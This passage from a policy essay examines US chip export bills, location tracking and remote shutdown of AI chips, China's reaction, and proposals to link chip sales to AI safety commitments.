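Congress may soon require checks of this kind. In March 2026, a House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable and using techniques already feasible when the bill became law.

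Despite the name, the mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The department could choose periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it could also accept statements from companies or require each chip to signal its location when it comes online. One method would be enough, so the department could comply with the law without changing the hardware.

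Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, rightly objects that an operator can remove the evidence before an inspection if its timing is predictable. Nuclear inspectors give short notice for this reason. The alleged smuggling scheme with replica servers suggests that inspectors who took only a simple inventory would also be easy to fool.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

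Foster wants the bill to pass, and the association's members would have to pay for the tracking, so neither is neutral. The evidence on basic feasibility favours Foster. Engineers had already demonstrated a location check on H100s, and less than three weeks after his interview Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for some customers. The association's concern about testing was still reasonable, because a check that works on cooperative customers' chips may not work against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

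Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and to verify it before they could connect. The Chip Security Act deals only with where chips are. An operating licence could include safety terms, but it would also allow the remote shutdown that China says it fears.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the other two:

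- **AI Overwatch Act:** This would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** This would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

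On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three bills. Faisal says his was the last approval the negotiators needed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported only that Scott had signalled support for measures committee members wanted in the package. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

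If all three pass, the United States will refuse to sell China its best chips, track the ones it sells elsewhere and try to slow China's production of a substitute. The last measure had no equivalent in 1938, because the United States could not stop Germany from making hydrogen. The 30-day review would give politicians another chance to stop a sale that officials had approved, as Ickes stopped the helium sale with a single vote.

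None of the bills' main provisions deals with the safety of AI models. At the Senate hearing, Scott spoke almost entirely about national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that AI development needed limits. But she argued that people should agree on keeping American AI technology from the Chinese military whatever they thought about regulating AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

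### China's response

China objected to location tracking in American chips before Congress had required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip and provide documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May, had not become law, and nobody had publicly shown that the H20 contained either feature.

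Nvidia replied within a week that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Nvidia was trying to save its sales, but the argument is sound for remote shutdown, since anyone who stole the supplier's keys could disable its customers' chips. It is weaker against location checks, which do not require the ability to turn a chip off.

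Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, then restricted imports of the H200 after the United States agreed to sell it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, believed that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outmanoeuvring the American strategy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, January 2026).

China's stated security concern was plausible, because American politicians were openly discussing how to track and disable exported chips. It was also convenient for a government that wanted customers for Huawei. Officials let several large internet companies have some H200s, which they presumably would not have done if hidden features had been their only concern. The government seems to have weighed the risk of depending on American chips against its companies' need for compute.

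Chinese companies and their government disagree about how much China's need for American chips matters. The companies have smuggled Nvidia chips and rented them abroad, and many evidently think the chips are worth the risk. The government also wants a domestic chip industry that the United States cannot cut off. Officials in Beijing can therefore block a deal that would suit a Chinese AI developer.

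Beijing objects to American refusals to sell chips as well as to the terms of American sales. When the three chip bills moved toward inclusion in the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Would safety terms speed the move to substitutes?

No major chip deal is known to have required AI models to be tested or their safeguards to be maintained, so the evidence comes from other kinds of terms. Buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, which have no AI chip industry of their own, have agreed to security checks and investment commitments. Huawei has postponed foreign sales. China, which has a domestic substitute, has turned down most of the H200s on offer. The small model of the buyer's choice would predict these responses.

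The two countries' responses are hard to compare, though, because the Emirates is an American defence partner and China is the country the controls target. China also discouraged purchases of the H20, which had no known tracking feature, so the conditions on the H200 cannot fully explain why it refused that chip. Huawei was trying to replace American chips before any of these conditions existed.

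In the short run, a Chinese company that rejects an American offer may have less compute, since Huawei already sells everything it makes. Over several years, the lost Nvidia sales would give Huawei and its suppliers a more secure market and more reason to build factories. The MATCH Act is meant to make that expansion harder.

The form of a safety condition probably matters as much as the burden it places on the buyer. A remote shutdown function gives Washington permanent power over the buyer's equipment, whereas a developer could keep a promise to publish safety test results without granting such power or letting an American official into its data centre. China might refuse both conditions, but its objections to the H20 apply mainly to remote shutdown. American negotiators do not appear to have tried asking for published test results.

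### The case for selling freely

Some American officials and companies prefer few conditions. They mainly argue that programmers write software for the chips they have, which makes switching expensive. By this argument, each Chinese developer that stays with Nvidia is one fewer helping Huawei the way DeepSeek has. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

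Nvidia made a broader version of this case against the Diffusion Rule. It said the Biden administration was undermining American leadership with a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*. It also lobbied successfully in 2025 against the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill to restrict chip exports. By November 2026 it was saying that Congress should decide which chips can go to countries of concern, and how many. Nvidia changed its position under heavy political pressure, so the change does not show that it now thinks its old arguments were mistaken.

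Unrestricted sales could also help safety later. If foreign developers still relied on American chips when the hardware for checking safety tests was ready, the supplier could offer it in the next generation of chips. A country that had already moved to its own chips would have no reason to accept it.

The argument against selling is that the buyer gets the compute immediately, while the supplier's influence depends on later purchases that may never happen. Newsday reports that Democratic senators opposed the H200 sales because the chips could help China's armed forces, make its cyberattacks more effective and strengthen its manufacturing. A supplier that sells without terms also asks for no safety commitments when the buyer needs the chips most.

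The disagreement is largely about whether China would let itself remain dependent on American chips. Its response to the H20 and H200 suggests that it would not, at least now that it has seen how quickly export controls can stop supply.

### Chips in return for safety commitments

Several researchers have proposed making access to chips depend on safety regulation. Haydn Belfield (2025) sets out a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. It would work in stages:

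1. Each country regulates its most advanced AI developers, using the amount of compute in a training run to decide which rules apply.
2. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, certifies the country's regulatory system.
3. Countries without a certified system cannot import advanced chips.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with other members, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. Chip export controls would help with the last of these. The plan offers countries more than Belfield's chip agreement does, because they would gain access to the products of AI as well as the hardware.

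*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible scheme in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than individual companies. Members could refuse to export chips to uncertified countries or to import products made with their AI. In civil aviation, international auditors similarly check whether each national regulator does its job. Foreign officials would not need to inspect every AI developer, but they would have to trust each country's regulator. The scheme also leaves out military AI, which worries Washington most.

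Conditions on a sale can be hard to enforce after delivery. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. AI chips would likewise keep working if a country lost its certification, unless they needed a licence that expired.

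The United States would also have to refuse chips to a friendly country that failed the safety standard. Its deal with the Emirates suggests it might not, since it gave up licensing in recognition of a military partnership and a promise of investment. And it would have to submit its own developers to the same certification, or other countries could fairly call the scheme a way to protect American companies.

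Bringing China in would be even harder. Huawei's output is still so small that American chips should be very valuable to Chinese developers. But those developers would accept only so many conditions to get them, and they already face demands for revenue, customer screening and remote-access controls. Beijing would also be unlikely to trust a certifying body led by the United States.

In a smaller bargain, the United States could waive the existing 25 per cent charge on H200 sales for Chinese developers that meet agreed standards for testing and safeguards. If Nvidia passes on the whole charge, a company that buys $1 billion of H200s pays $250 million extra, so it would save money if it could meet the standards for less than that. American testers could check much of a developer's compliance without entering China by downloading its open-weight models. They could not check models that the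 company kept private, and anyone could still remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.
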